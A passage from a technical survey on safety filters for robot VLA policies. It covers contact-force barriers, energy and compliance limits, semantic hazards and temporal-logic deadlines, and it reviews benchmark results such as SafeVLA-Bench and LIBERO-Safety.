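A policy that has learned to go around a bottle needs no detector or keep-out region at run time. It is also less likely to reach unfamiliar states, because no shield pushes it off its own path. In the Safety-CHORES tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the safety-trained policies had 76% to 86% lower safety cost than the standard ones, a larger reduction than the VICS-G shield achieved on any standard policy. They also had higher task success.

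This kind of training gives up the formal guarantee that a barrier filter provides. Hu and colleagues object that it makes safety a soft objective, with nothing to enforce a boundary at run time. A barrier filter's guarantee depends on assumptions that an engineer can list and test one by one, such as the accuracy of the obstacle's position. For a trained policy, engineers have only its failure rate on the episodes they ran, and further training may change its behaviour without warning. ShieldVLA does not restore the guarantee, because its critic is a learned approximation used only during training.

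Safety training and filtering can complement each other. VICS-G also lowered the safety cost of the safety-trained policies. Alshiekh and colleagues earlier advised keeping the shield after training, because a learner penalized for each unsafe action may still take unsafe actions under its final policy.

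## Tasks that require contact

Safety filters and safety training both need a definition of what counts as unsafe. Most of the filters described so far define it as touching anything other than the target. That definition works for a robot carrying a carton past a wine bottle, but not for contact-rich manipulation, such as inserting a plug, wiping a table or opening a drawer, where the robot has to touch something and keep pressing on it. Agarwal restricts his filter to hazards the robot should leave alone, and writes that tasks requiring contact with the hazard "call for constraints beyond a strict keep-out region".

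### Exempting the target

The usual workaround, used in AEGIS, KNOWS and VLPSA, is to put no keep-out region around the object the robot must touch. The arm can then reach the object, but the filter no longer limits how it makes contact, so the hand may arrive at full speed or push as hard as the motors allow.

A region around the target would not limit contact force, because the barrier that Hu and colleagues use depends only on geometry. A gripper resting on a box and one crushing it have almost the same barrier value h. Bolla notes that none of the barrier and guidance methods he reviews for VLA policies predicts contact forces or the motion of pushed objects. His lookahead filter predicts both by simulating them.

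Exemptions are also broader than the task needs. Once VLPSA deletes a bowl from its map, the forearm is allowed to hit the bowl, not just the fingers. A more precise rule would list which parts of the robot may touch each object, but it still would not limit contact force.

When a robot carries an object, the object starts outside the safe set because it is resting on something, and the robot has to put it down at the end. A filter that protects the object must therefore exempt the surface under it. Insertion is harder to allow, because enlarging every obstacle by 5 cm, one of the settings for whole-arm protection, closes every hole narrower than 10 cm, including any socket a plug would fit.

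### How hard VLA policies press

Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, measured what standard success rates leave out. They ran 18 policies on LIBERO and nine on RoboCasa-365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, without changing the tasks. They then checked each recorded episode against these limits:

- 200 newtons (N) for any contact force, with separate checks for the arm and the held object pressing on furniture
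- 5 mm of movement for any object that is not the target
- 15 degrees of tilt for an object the robot is carrying
- 2 cm of downward slip in the grip
- 87 newton-metres of torque at any joint, the limit of the strongest joints on the Franka arm
- no contact between parts of the arm

The force limit, roughly the weight of 20 kg, comes from a technical specification for robots that work alongside people. Fan and colleagues use it as a stand-in, not as a certified limit for these tasks, and a fragile object could break under much less force.

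Scoring contact tasks also requires exemptions. Sliding a bottle into a wine rack means tilting it, so the benchmark drops the tilt limit for the whole episode in that task. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this can miss violations in phases where the limit should apply.

Fifteen of the LIBERO policies completed more than 90% of episodes, yet 18% to 28% of their episodes broke at least one limit. π0.5 completed 96.6% of episodes and stayed within the limits in 77.6%. On RoboCasa-365, 38% to 56% of each policy's successful episodes were unsafe. The most successful policy, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, completed 81.9% of episodes but only 50.1% were safe, about the same share as for policies that completed half as many episodes.

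The type of violation depends on the task. In LIBERO's Spatial suite, π0.5 moved a bystander object too far in 23.5% of episodes and exceeded the force limit in 1%. In the Goal suite, which includes fixtures such as a wine rack, it moved a bystander object too far in 9.5% of episodes and exceeded the force limit in 23.5%. On RoboCasa-365, the nine policies exceeded 200 N in 34% to 52% of their episodes. A filter that protects only bystander objects would not prevent most of those force violations.

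The totals also depend on the force limit. This table shows the average share of safe episodes when Fan and colleagues changed only that limit.

| Force limit (N) | Safe episodes, LIBERO (%) | Safe episodes, RoboCasa-365 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60.9 | 26.3 |
| 200 | 78.1 | 49.1 |
| 500 | 87.0 | 76.8 |

Some tasks may make violations hard to avoid. In one RoboCasa-365 task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every policy broke a limit in every successful episode. When turning on a microwave, even the best policy broke a limit in 57.1% of its successful episodes. Fan and colleagues say this does not prove that the violations are unavoidable, and that somebody must decide whether to relax the limit or expect better behaviour.

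The recorded forces are approximate because the simulator resolves contact once per time step, which smooths out brief peaks, and because part of each value comes from the physics engine. In a small trial on a physical SO-101 arm, which checked only two kinds of limit, 4 of 26 successful episodes were unsafe.

Fan and colleagues also used the safety labels for training. They paired safe and unsafe successful episodes that began from the same state and fine-tuned π0.5 to prefer the safe one. The share of safe episodes rose from 85.0% to 90.8% on average over three training runs, while success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. They tested on the Spatial suite, where excess force is rare, so the result is little evidence about whether this training can teach a policy to press gently.

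### A barrier on contact force

A designer can put force directly into the barrier function:

h = F_max − F

Here F is the measured contact force and F_max is the limit. To relate force to motion, the filter needs a model of the contact. The simplest treats the surface as a spring, with F = k·x, where x is how far the hand has pushed past the point of first contact and k is the stiffness in newtons per metre. A hand that pushes in at speed v raises the force at the rate k·v, so ḣ = −k·v, and the barrier condition ḣ ≥ −α·h becomes

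v ≤ α·(F_max − F)/k

Suppose the limit is 30 N, the current force is 20 N, the stiffness is 10,000 N/m and α = 10. The filter allows a speed of 10 × 10/10,000 = 0.01 m/s, or 10 mm/s. At that speed, the hand moves 0.5 mm during a 50-millisecond command and the force rises by 5 N to 25 N. The next two commands can add at most 2.5 N and 1.25 N, so the force approaches 30 N without exceeding it.

If the true stiffness is 50,000 N/m, perhaps because the hand is pressing on a metal plate instead of a wooden board, the same 0.5 mm adds 25 N and the force reaches 45 N. At the next update the filter detects the violation and commands a retreat at 15 mm/s, which lowers the force to 7.5 N. If the policy keeps pushing, the filter then allows 22.5 mm/s and the force climbs to nearly 64 N. The next retreat pulls the hand off the surface, so a steady push has become a series of impacts.

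With these settings, each command may use up half the remaining margin if the stiffness estimate is right, so the force limit holds as long as the true stiffness is no more than twice the estimate. The same bound on the gain applies to any filter with a fixed update interval. At a 50-millisecond interval, the gain can be at most 20 per second, and underestimating the stiffness fivefold raises the effective gain from 10 to 50.

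A filter designed for the highest plausible stiffness avoids the overshoot but slows the robot down. If that stiffness is 50,000 N/m, the filter allows a speed of only 2 mm/s when the contact force is 20 N. On the 10,000 N/m surface, raising the force from 20 to 29 N then takes about 1.1 seconds instead of 0.2. On a sponge of 1,000 N/m, the same increase takes more than 11 seconds.

*Barrier functions enable safety-conscious force-feedback control* (Dawson, Garrett and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety filter with one barrier for each of the three force directions and three torque directions, and proves that it works without a value for the contact stiffness k. Stiffness only multiplies the gain α. If a velocity satisfies the safety condition with some positive number c in place of α/k, it satisfies the original condition with α = kc. Any positive α keeps the robot in the safe set, so the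 guarantee holds for any positive k.

The proof holds in continuous time, where the gain can be arbitrarily high, but a digital filter has a maximum gain, so the contact's stiffness matters again. Dawson and colleagues suggest a default of 1 for the number that, together with the stiffness, sets the gain. At a stiffness of 10,000 N/m, this default would give a gain of 10,000 per second. Their controller ran at 30 updates per second, which allows a gain of about 30 per second. Their main task, carrying a bulky object together with a person, is more forgiving because a person's arms yield when pushed.

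In a simpler test, a two-armed TIAGo robot was given a 25 N force limit, and a bag was hung from its hand. The arm held a 20 N load still and lowered the bag when another 5 N was added. A conventional spring-like controller, tuned as stiff as it could be without instability, could not hold up even the 20 N load. Lowering the bag did not reduce the force until the bag reached the floor, because a hanging weight, unlike a spring, pulls equally hard at any height. The test used no learned policy, but the force-limiting controller tracks a desired hand pose, which a VLA policy could supply.

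A filter of this kind needs a force sensor, usually at the wrist. The sensor also registers the weight of the gripper, which Dawson and colleagues measured and subtracted beforehand, and of whatever the robot picks up. A 1 kg carton adds about 10 N, a third of the limit in the example. A wrist sensor misses anything that presses on the forearm.

Some tasks need a minimum force as well as a maximum. A cloth must press on the table to wipe it, and fingers must grip hard enough to hold an object without crushing it. *Learning Stable In-Grasp Manipulation in a Non-Dropping Action Space* (2026) uses a barrier filter beneath a reinforcement-learning policy for in-grasp manipulation to keep each fingertip's force between two limits. The filter's quadratic program always has a solution because the filter can remove all of the extra force that moves the object.

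Keeping a wiping force between 5 and 30 N is harder on a stiffer table. At a stiffness of 10,000 N/m, the whole range corresponds to 2.5 mm of hand movement, and at 50,000 N/m to 0.5 mm.

### The moment of touching

Before the hand touches anything, the contact force is zero and small movements don't change it. L_g h is therefore zero, and every command satisfies the barrier condition, as in the quadrotor model by Brunke and colleagues. The force barrier doesn't limit the speed of a hand 1 mm from a table.

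At first contact, the permitted speed drops suddenly to α·F_max/k, which is 30 mm/s in the example. A hand that arrives at 0.25 m/s would have to lose 88% of its speed at once, which no motor can do. The jump also breaks the smoothness assumption behind the invariance theorem.

The hand's momentum alone can break the limit. If a hand with an effective mass of 3 kg hits a spring-like surface and the motors stop pushing at that instant, the surface absorbs the kinetic energy and the peak force is

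F = v·√(m·k)

At 0.25 m/s and a stiffness of 10,000 N/m, the contact force peaks at 43 N, 27 milliseconds after first contact. At 50,000 N/m, it peaks at 97 N after 12 milliseconds. A filter that updates every 50 milliseconds may miss the whole event.

In the SafeVLA-Bench episodes that broke the force limit, the force typically stayed above it for a single 50-millisecond control step on LIBERO and for four steps on RoboCasa-365. Bystander objects that the robot had pushed too far stayed out of place for 42 to 47 steps. Fan and colleagues add that the force gives little gradual warning before it crosses the limit. A filter that reacts to measured force has to run much faster than the policy issues commands, and even then something else has to slow the hand before contact.

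### Limiting speed and energy

One way to slow the hand is to keep the barrier around the target but allow a small approach speed at its surface:

ḣ ≥ −α·h − v_touch

Here h is again the clearance. With α = 5 and a touch speed of 0.02 m/s, the hand may approach at up to 0.17 m/s from 3 cm away and at up to 0.02 m/s when it arrives. On the 10,000 N/m surface, a 3 kg hand that then stops pushing would produce a peak force of about 3.5 N. The filter needs the distance to the target, and if the camera overestimates it by 2 cm, the hand arrives at 0.12 m/s and the peak is about 21 N. A position error therefore increases the force, but the filter still limits the arrival speed, which an exemption would not do.

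The other way is to limit kinetic energy, which needs no distance at all. Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ContactRL*, did this for a robot that picks small objects out of a person's palm. A reinforcement-learning policy chooses the motion, and a barrier beneath it uses

h = E_max − ½·m·v²

with a mass of 0.93 kg and an energy budget of 0.30 joules. The filter has a simple solution: if the commanded speed exceeds √(2·E_max/m), about 0.80 m/s, it scales the velocity down to that speed without changing its direction.

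Mulkana and colleagues argue that limiting energy avoids modelling the contact and keeps the force below 50 N, their threshold for discomfort. However, force also depends on stiffness. When an immovable surface absorbs energy E like a spring of stiffness k, the peak force is √(2·E·k). At 0.30 joules, this stays below 50 N only if k is below about 4,200 N/m, and it reaches 77 N at 10,000 N/m. The energy budget they chose by experiment therefore still depends on an assumption about stiffness. A hand that gives way would lower the peak, but the figure of 0.93 kg appears to cover only the end effector, and the moving links behind it would add energy.

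An energy limit also doesn't restrict the force of a slow push. A hand that presses on a wall barely moves, so it has almost no kinetic energy, however much force its motors apply. The limit therefore suits a brief touch better than wiping or insertion.

In 360 physical handovers with twelve participants and five objects, the force on the palm stayed below 10 N throughout and below 7 N in 95% of trials. The policy's training, which rewarded gentle contact, may explain much of this result. In simulation, a version trained only to reach the object exceeded 50 N in 52% of episodes. Adding the force reward cut this to 13%, and adding terms for smooth motion and a slower final approach cut it to 0.2%. The hardware trials had no condition without the barrier, so the barrier's contribution is unknown. Participants were also told to act cautiously, and some moved their hands to help the robot complete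 the pick-up.

### Compliance and passivity

A third approach changes how the arm responds to contact. An impedance controller makes the hand behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to its commanded position. If the spring has a stiffness of 1,000 N/m and an object stops the hand 2 cm short of that position, the hand pushes with 20 N.

This puts the robot's spring in series with the surface's, and two springs in series are softer than either one alone. With a robot stiffness of 1,000 N/m, the combined stiffness is 909 N/m against the 10,000 N/m surface and 980 N/m against the 50,000 N/m surface, so the fivefold error in the earlier example almost disappears. A force barrier can use 1,000 N/m as a safe upper bound for k, which lets the commanded position advance at 100 mm/s when the force is 20 N. One 50-millisecond command then adds at most 5 N on any surface. The wiping range of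 5 to 30 N also widens to about 2.5 cm of commanded movement.

LIBERO-format displacements are at most 5 cm, so a spring of 600 N/m limits the steady force to 30 N without a force sensor. The first impact can exceed this limit because the hand's mass adds to the force.

Low stiffness makes the arm less accurate. A sideways push of 20 N moves a hand with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m by 2 cm, which is far too much for finding a socket. *ContactDP* (2026), which uses a diffusion policy for tight insertion, avoids the problem by making the arm stiff sideways, to keep the connector aligned, and soft along the insertion axis, to limit the pushing force. The policy moves a virtual target in small increments while a faster controller follows it. *Diffusion-Based Impedance Learning for Contact-Rich Manipulation Tasks* (2025) instead uses a diffusion model to adapt the stiffness by direction, and compares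 this with constant stiffness on a physical KUKA arm inserting pegs of increasingly complex shape.

Changing the stiffness during contact creates a new hazard. A robot is passive if it cannot give its surroundings more energy than it had stored at the start plus what they have given it. A fixed spring with a damper is passive because it can only return the energy put into stretching it. Suppose the hand is blocked 2 cm short of its target and the controller raises the stiffness from 200 to 1,000 N/m. The stored energy rises from 0.04 to 0.20 joules, and the motors supply the extra 0.16. If the obstruction then slips away, that extra energy alone could accelerate a 3 kg hand to about 0.33 m/s.

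A barrier can enforce passivity, commonly through an "energy tank". The controller keeps a running total of energy, adding what the damper absorbs and subtracting what each increase in stiffness requires. This total serves as the barrier function h, and the filter rejects any stiffness increase that would empty the tank too quickly. Passivity limits only the energy, so the designer still needs a force limit.

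The methods differ in what they need to measure and in what they leave uncovered:

| Method | What it needs | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Force barrier | Contact force, and an upper bound on stiffness | The first impact |
| Speed limit near the target | Distance to the target, and speed | Sustained pushing |
| Energy barrier | Moving mass and speed, plus stiffness to turn a force limit into a budget | Sustained pushing |
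| Compliance | The gap between commanded and actual position | The first impact, and accuracy |
| Passivity | Force and velocity, to track energy | Any particular force limit |

Speed limits, compliance and force barriers leave different gaps, so a wiping or insertion task would probably need a speed limit before contact and both compliance and a force barrier during it. The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) lists similar requirements: reliable force sensing, controllers that prioritize regulating force, and run-time mechanisms that enforce hard limits. It describes filters as especially useful near transitions, such as first contact or the start of sliding. To switch between the two regimes, the robot has to know when contact begins, which cameras often can't show.

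### What researchers have tested beneath learned policies

No one seems to have published an experiment that places a force barrier beneath a VLA policy. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that researchers have not agreed on how to build safety into a learned policy, particularly for contact-rich tasks.

The closest work is by Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *CompliantVLA-adaptor*, who combined VLA policies with variable compliance. Their starting point is that these policies output positions and the controller tracks them rigidly, so a robot told to insert a USB cable keeps pushing when it meets resistance. The adaptor leaves the policy's weights alone and works at three speeds:

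1. About once a second, a vision-language model (GPT-4o-mini) reads the camera images, the instruction and the measured force. It decides whether the robot is moving freely, approaching, in contact or retreating, and picks a stiffness for each direction, high in free motion and low in contact.
2. About three times a second, the VLA policy outputs a new action chunk.
3. A thousand times a second, the controller reads the force sensor and follows the commanded positions. When the force passes a threshold, it multiplies the stiffness by a factor that can go as low as 0.2.

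The fast loop matters most for safety, because when a robot moves at 0.25 m/s, a collision can be over long before the vision-language model responds. The force-based scaling begins only after the force passes the threshold, so the threshold has to be below the force that does damage. The scaling factor never falls below 0.2, so the arm never becomes completely soft. With a chosen stiffness of 1,000 N/m, a hand blocked 5 cm short of its target would push with 50 N at first and 10 N after the full reduction. When the force falls, the stiffness can rise again, and a spring gains energy as its stiffness rises. Zhang and colleagues choose the damping to suppress oscillation, but that alone does not make a spring with changing stiffness passive.

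The adaptor was tested with π0, RDT-1B and OpenVLA-OFT on eight simulated tasks from LIBERO and ManiSkill, including precise insertion, shape sorting and opening drawers, and on real hardware. Each policy ran with its usual position control and again with the adaptor, under the same force limit. The paper reports higher success and fewer force violations with the adaptor, and attributes most of the remaining failures to slight misalignment or slipping instead of excessive force. The comparison tests the adaptor as a whole, so it doesn't show how well a fixed, soft spring would have worked without the vision-language model.

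*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) tests a learned shield on a contact task, wiping a table, as well as on picking, placing and stacking. Like the filter for the bag of sweets, the shield approximates the reachability value V, but it takes the safety constraint as a written instruction. In the tests, it reduced violations and transferred partially to constraints absent from training. Because it works from camera images, it would probably have difficulty distinguishing 10 N of force on the table from 50 N, which look much the same.

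*Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (2026) notes that existing learned methods can insert parts under considerable uncertainty, but do not let an engineer set a force limit at deployment that the robot will obey. A policy that learned to insert a steel peg at 40 N will not press more gently on a plastic part. This problem can occur even when the success rate is high, since the plastic part may go in and crack.

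## Semantic hazards and what a barrier cannot express

A force barrier could protect the plastic part only if someone had set the force limit for plastic, because the wrist sensor reads 40 N whether the part is plastic or steel. This is a semantic hazard, a danger that depends on what things are or mean and not only on where they are. Most of the filters described so far cannot represent such hazards, because they model both a wine bottle and a bottle of bleach as ellipsoids.

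### What a hazard needs before it can become a barrier

The barrier condition ḣ ≥ −α·h can hold off a danger only if three things are true:

1. Someone has named it. The function h is negative in some states because a person or a program decided that those states are unacceptable.
2. It is a function of a state that the robot can estimate.
3. Commands can influence that function in time. L_g h must not be zero, and the motors must be strong enough to act before h reaches zero.

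A glass on a table meets all three conditions once a detector has found it. A barrier can't express a gas leak if the robot has no gas sensor, and it can't prevent the fall of a plate that has already left the gripper.

A barrier can handle many semantic hazards once they are identified, which suggests using a language model to identify them and the barrier to enforce the resulting constraints.

### From facts about objects to limits on motion

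*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter built this way. The system reconstructs a scene from 50 to 200 colour-and-depth images, separates the objects, and gives each one the closest label from a fixed list of categories. It then queries the language model GPT-4o about the object in the gripper and each object in the scene. For a cup of water near a laptop, the answers are that holding the cup above the laptop is unsafe, that the robot should approach with caution, and that it should not rotate the cup freely.

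Each answer changes a different part of the quadratic program (QP).

The system uses the answer about position to add a barrier. To forbid the space above the laptop, it copies the laptop's point cloud, lifts the copy out of the robot's workspace, and fits a superquadric around both. A superquadric is a shape like an ellipsoid that can be squared off until it is almost a box. Its function g equals 1 on the surface and is greater than 1 outside, so the barrier is h = g − 1. The system handles 12 spatial relationships this way, including "under" and "around".

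The answer about caution changes the gain. The ordinary filter uses α(h) = h², and the cautious one uses α(h) = h²/4. Suppose the forbidden region has an elliptical cross-section that reaches 25 cm from its centre. At 10 cm from the boundary, the ordinary filter limits the hand's approach speed to about 8 cm per second and the cautious one to about 2 cm per second.

The answer about rotation only adds a penalty to the QP's objective, which discourages tilting the cup but does not forbid it. Brunke and colleagues chose this softer form so that the QP would have a solution more often. In their tests it cut the hand's median rotation speed by 75%, but it does not guarantee against spilling. A hard constraint is easy to write, for example with h = 15° minus the tilt, but it would miss part of the hazard, because water also spills when a level cup stops abruptly. Braking at 2.1 m/s², the rate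 that a torque barrier required in an earlier example, tilts the water's surface by about 12 degrees in an upright cup, so the filter's own correction could cause a spill.

The region above the laptop also has no upper limit, so the hand has to go around it, whereas it could pass over an ordinary obstacle. A policy that heads straight across is likely to stall against the region's wide, nearly flat face.

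### What the experiments measured

Brunke and colleagues tested the filter on a Franka FR3 arm that a person steered remotely. They used five trajectories for each of eight combinations of scene and held object, and recorded the share of time steps in which any constraint was broken. The table gives the averages.

| Objects in the scene | In the gripper | No filter (%) | Geometric filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
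| Books | Dry sponge | 11.1 | 0 |
| Books | Cup of water | 70.4 | 65.0 |
| Laptop, books | Nothing | 36.3 | 0 |
| Laptop, books | Lit candle | 65.2 | 51.3 |
| Laptop, books | Cup of water | 59.4 | 41.9 |
| Balloons, paper towel | Cup of water | 28.1 | 0 |
| Balloons, paper towel | Lit candle | 50.3 | 49.9 |
| Balloons, paper towel | Knife | 49.1 | 30.9 |

The violation rate with the semantic filter was 0% in every row. The geometric filter removed every violation when the held object was harmless in that scene, but left most violations when the object was hazardous. This is good evidence that collision avoidance does little against semantic hazards.

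The 0% violation rates are weaker evidence because Brunke and colleagues counted violations against the constraints that their own system had generated. The rates show that the QP enforced those constraints, but not whether any were missing, since a language model that returned no semantic constraints would also have scored 0%.

They measured the quality of the list separately, against more than 50 correct constraints they had written down. With one question per prompt, GPT-4o found 99% of the correct constraints (recall), and 60% of the constraints it proposed were correct (precision). When a single prompt asked for everything at once, recall fell to 78% and precision to 29%.

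For a scene with 100 real hazards, the better method would return about 165 constraints, of which 66 would be unnecessary, and would miss one hazard. Unnecessary constraints are safer than missed hazards, but each one takes away some of the space the arm needs. Both error rates may be optimistic because Brunke and colleagues adjusted the prompt until it was accurate enough on the validation set. Even if the model misses only 1% of hazards, a kitchen with 20 real hazards has an 18% chance that at least one has no barrier, assuming the misses are independent.

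Asking one question at a time is slow. One cluttered test scene had 17 objects, and with 12 relationships to check for each, that makes about 200 questions per held object. The system repeats each question several times and takes the majority answer. It could do this in advance because the scenes were static unless the robot moved something.

They also ran the filter beneath diffusion policies on five transport tasks in a real kitchen, where it stopped the robot from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a pressurised spray can on a stove. For these tasks they report barrier values but no task completion rate. In a small user study, people who steered the arm with the filter moved bottles slightly faster than people without it (132 completions an hour against 120) and spent no time in violation, compared with 5% for those without it.

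### A semantic filter beneath a VLA policy

*Graph-Fused Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gu, Cheng and Gao, 2026) puts a filter of the same design beneath a VLA policy that controls two arms, whereas the kitchen policies were not VLA models. A vision-language model updates the labelled obstacles about five times a second, and a separate computer solves the QP 500 times a second. The preprint reports average success rates across 18 tasks of 40.8% for a basic VLA policy, 69.2% for the improved policy with a geometric filter, and 94.4% for the improved policy with the semantic filter. On a task that involved avoiding a candle, success rose from 20.0% with the geometric filter to 96.3% with the semantic filter.

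These figures deserve little weight. The preprint's table of constraint violations matches the table by Brunke and colleagues digit for digit, including the standard deviations and 26 non-zero numbers in all, although the preprint uses different robots and has a yellow ball, a funnel and a golf ball in place of the sponge, candle and knife. Two separate experiments could not produce that match by chance, so the table adds no independent evidence that semantic filters work.

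The success rates are also hard to interpret. No condition runs the improved policy without a filter, so the effect of the geometric filter is mixed with that of a better policy. The semantic filter also raised success at plain tasks such as grasping dice and stacking cubes, where it is unclear what hazard it removed. Gu and colleagues credit better assignment of tasks to hands, but a filter that edits commands doesn't assign tasks. There seems to be no reliable measurement yet of a semantic barrier filter's effect beneath a VLA policy.

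### Six hazards against the three conditions

The table applies the three conditions to six household hazards. The verdicts are this reference's own analysis and do not come from the cited works.

| Hazard | Can someone name it in advance? | What the robot must estimate | Can commands act in time? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cup of water over electronics | Yes | Positions of the cup and the device | Yes | Geometry once named |
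| A knife pointed at a person | Yes | Direction of the blade, position of the person | Usually | Geometry once named |
| A hot pan that looks like a cold one | Yes | Temperature | Yes, once the robot has the temperature | Geometry, given a heat sensor |
| Two chemicals that must not mix | Yes, if someone identifies both | What each container holds and has held | Yes, before pouring | Needs memory |
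| A stove left on | Yes | State of the burner, time since last use | Only if the robot goes and turns it off | Needs a deadline |
| The wrong medicine, picked up flawlessly | Only by someone who knows which one is right | Which medicine the person needs | Yes, but no geometric limit calls for it | Lies in the goal |

Even when a hazard can be written as geometry, as with the knife, the barrier can take some care to design. Suppose the angle θ between the blade and the direction of the person must be at least 60 degrees, written as h = 0.5 − cos θ ≥ 0. If the robot picks up the knife with the blade already pointing at the person, then θ = 0 and h = −0.5, and the barrier condition requires h to increase. But the cosine is flat at θ = 0, so a small turn of the wrist does not change h to first order, L_g h is zero, and the QP has no solution. A designer has to treat that state separately, for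 example by commanding a turn in either direction. The barrier also needs a wrist that is free to turn. Hu and colleagues locked the gripper's orientation in their tests of AEGIS, which would leave the controller almost no way to satisfy this constraint.

A person who steps in front of the blade can also make h negative faster than any wrist can turn.

The robot cannot reliably estimate the pan's temperature from an ordinary camera, because an image of a pan at 200 °C can be the same as one of a cold pan. Fan and colleagues similarly write that their benchmark would need additional signals to cover thermal damage, real spills and closeness to people. Thermal sensing would supply one such signal, and *SafeDojo* cites two VLA projects that add it, Safe-Night VLA and ThermoAct. With a temperature reading, the barrier can treat a hot pan as a keep-out region with a gap at the handle. Without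 one, the designer can treat every pan on a stove as hot, which is safe but prevents the robot from clearing a cold stove.

### Rules with a memory or a deadline

A barrier function is evaluated on the present state, but whether it is dangerous to pour bleach into a bucket depends on what somebody poured in earlier. The bucket may look the same either way.

The standard remedy is to include the relevant history in the state, as in the water-tank shield by Alshiekh and colleagues. The system keeps a marker for each container and sets it when an acid goes in. While the marker is set, the space above that container is a keep-out region for the bleach bottle. But the marker reflects only what the system observed. If somebody put the acid in before the robot entered the room, the marker is wrong, and the safety proof still succeeds because it assumes the marker is correct.

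Setting the marker also changes the safe set abruptly. If the bleach bottle is already over the bucket at that moment, the robot starts outside the new safe set, so the barrier theorem no longer applies. WBAG's guarantee has the same gap at the moment of the grasp.

The stove is harder because the danger comes from something the robot fails to do. A robot that stands still never enters a keep-out region, but the burner stays on. Engineers write rules for such hazards in temporal logic. *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions* (2026) specifies tasks for VLA policies in this form, using three operators with time limits: "always" requires a condition throughout an interval, "eventually" requires it at some time in the interval, and "until" requires one condition to hold until another does. The rule for the stove could be that whenever a pan leaves a lit burner, the burner is eventually off within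 60 seconds.

A barrier can enforce a deadline if it changes over time. Suppose that the hand is 80 cm from the stove's knob and must come within 5 cm of it in 10 seconds. Let the allowed distance start at 85 cm and shrink by 8 cm per second, so that it reaches 5 cm at the deadline, and set

h = allowed distance − actual distance

Initially, h is 5 cm. If the policy keeps the hand still, h falls by 8 cm per second, and with α = 5 the barrier condition starts moving the hand toward the knob after about 0.4 seconds. From then on, the hand must move fast enough to stay within the shrinking limit. A hand that can manage only 6 cm per second will miss the deadline. *Control Barrier Functions with Actuation Constraints under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) deals with actuation limits of this kind.

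Lars Lindemann and Dimos Dimarogonas published barrier functions for signal temporal logic, a version of the logic for measured quantities, in 2019, and researchers have since extended the idea. An "or" is awkward because it takes the larger of two barrier functions, which has a kink where the two are equal. *Handling Disjunctions in Signal Temporal Logic Based Control Through Nonsmooth Barrier Functions* (2022) uses barrier functions with such kinks. *Control Barrier Functions for the Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks* (2025) aims to cover every formula in the logic, using regions that move and shrink over time like the allowed distance above.

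Barrier functions can therefore express deadlines mathematically, but a filter beneath a VLA policy still faces two practical difficulties. Bringing the hand to the knob does not turn the knob, and a filter that also turned it would have taken over the task. It would be more natural for a planner to give the policy a new instruction.

The other difficulty is deciding whether a statement such as "the burner is off" is true. Temporal-logic rules are built from such statements, and a program has to evaluate each one from sensor data. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* that this step breaks down with camera images because it needs extra learned modules that are expensive and brittle. They instead compare the current image with reference images in a neural network's internal representation, and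 treat the statement as true if they are close enough. This avoids a separate detector for each statement, but the result depends on which images the network represents as similar.

Many temporal-logic tools only monitor. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes systems that check a rule during execution and can halt the policy so that a person can step in. Fan and colleagues instead apply the logic after execution, writing each limit as a formula and computing the margin by which a recorded episode met or broke it, so that a 500 N impact counts as worse than a 201 N one. Halting suits a rule that something must never happen. When a rule requires something to happen eventually, halting guarantees failure unless a person steps in.

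### When the danger is in the goal

Fetching the wrong medicine is a different sort of problem, because the robot can pick up the wrong box and bring it to the bedside while keeping every clearance, force and tilt within limits.

A filter could in principle keep the robot away from every medicine box except the right one. KNOWS does something similar, but it identifies the target from the policy's attention, so if the policy has chosen the wrong box, the filter would let the robot reach it. To prevent this, the filter would need its own information about which medicine the person should take, and that information may be on a prescription in another room.

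*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence of how often a policy fails without hitting anything. The benchmark has 75 simulated tasks in five suites, each with three levels of difficulty. The four physical suites cover gripping an object at a suitable place, working alongside a simulated person, avoiding clutter on the table, and avoiding a human hand that holds something in mid-air. The fifth, on semantic safety, tests whether a model refuses a dangerous instruction.

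Eight VLA models were tested on the physical suites after training on up to 19,664 collision-free demonstrations, which a motion planner generated and people screened. The hardest level was not in the training data. Any violation ended the episode as a failure, so only episodes without violations could count as successes. The table gives the results for π0.5, which did best overall.

| Suite | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) |
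|---|---|---|---|
| Gripping at a suitable place | 78.7 | 59.3 | 35.3 |
| Working alongside a person | 84.7 | 88.7 | 83.3 |
| Avoiding clutter on the table | 58.0 | 62.7 | 56.7 |
| Avoiding a hand with an object | 55.3 | 58.7 | 51.3 |

Across these 12 figures, π0.5 succeeded in an average of 64% of episodes, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 in 57%, the older π0 in 15% and OpenVLA in 8%.

The collision rates matter more for a geometric filter. On the hardest level with a hand in the way, π0.5 succeeded in 51.3% of episodes, collided in 10.0%, and failed without a collision in almost 39%. On the easiest clutter tasks, it succeeded in 58.0% and collided in 2.7%. Even a filter that turned every collision into a success would raise these success rates only to about 61%. Cui and colleagues attribute the other failures mostly to misunderstood instructions and to poor paths, in which the arm hesitates, oscillates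 or gets stuck. In scenes with several similar objects, the robot often made a stable, collision-free grasp of the wrong one. They give examples of this but do not report how often it happened.

Filters can help more when a policy has not had such training. Without any training on the benchmark's tasks, π0.5 collided in 75.7% of episodes, and after training on demonstrations without obstacles it still collided in 60.3%. Cui and colleagues also built a filter that corrects a whole chunk of commands using the distance to obstacles. In a demonstration on a real arm, π0 knocked over a fragile bottle without the filter and went around the bottle with it. The filter would have steered around an empty plastic bottle in the same way, because its barrier does not represent fragility.

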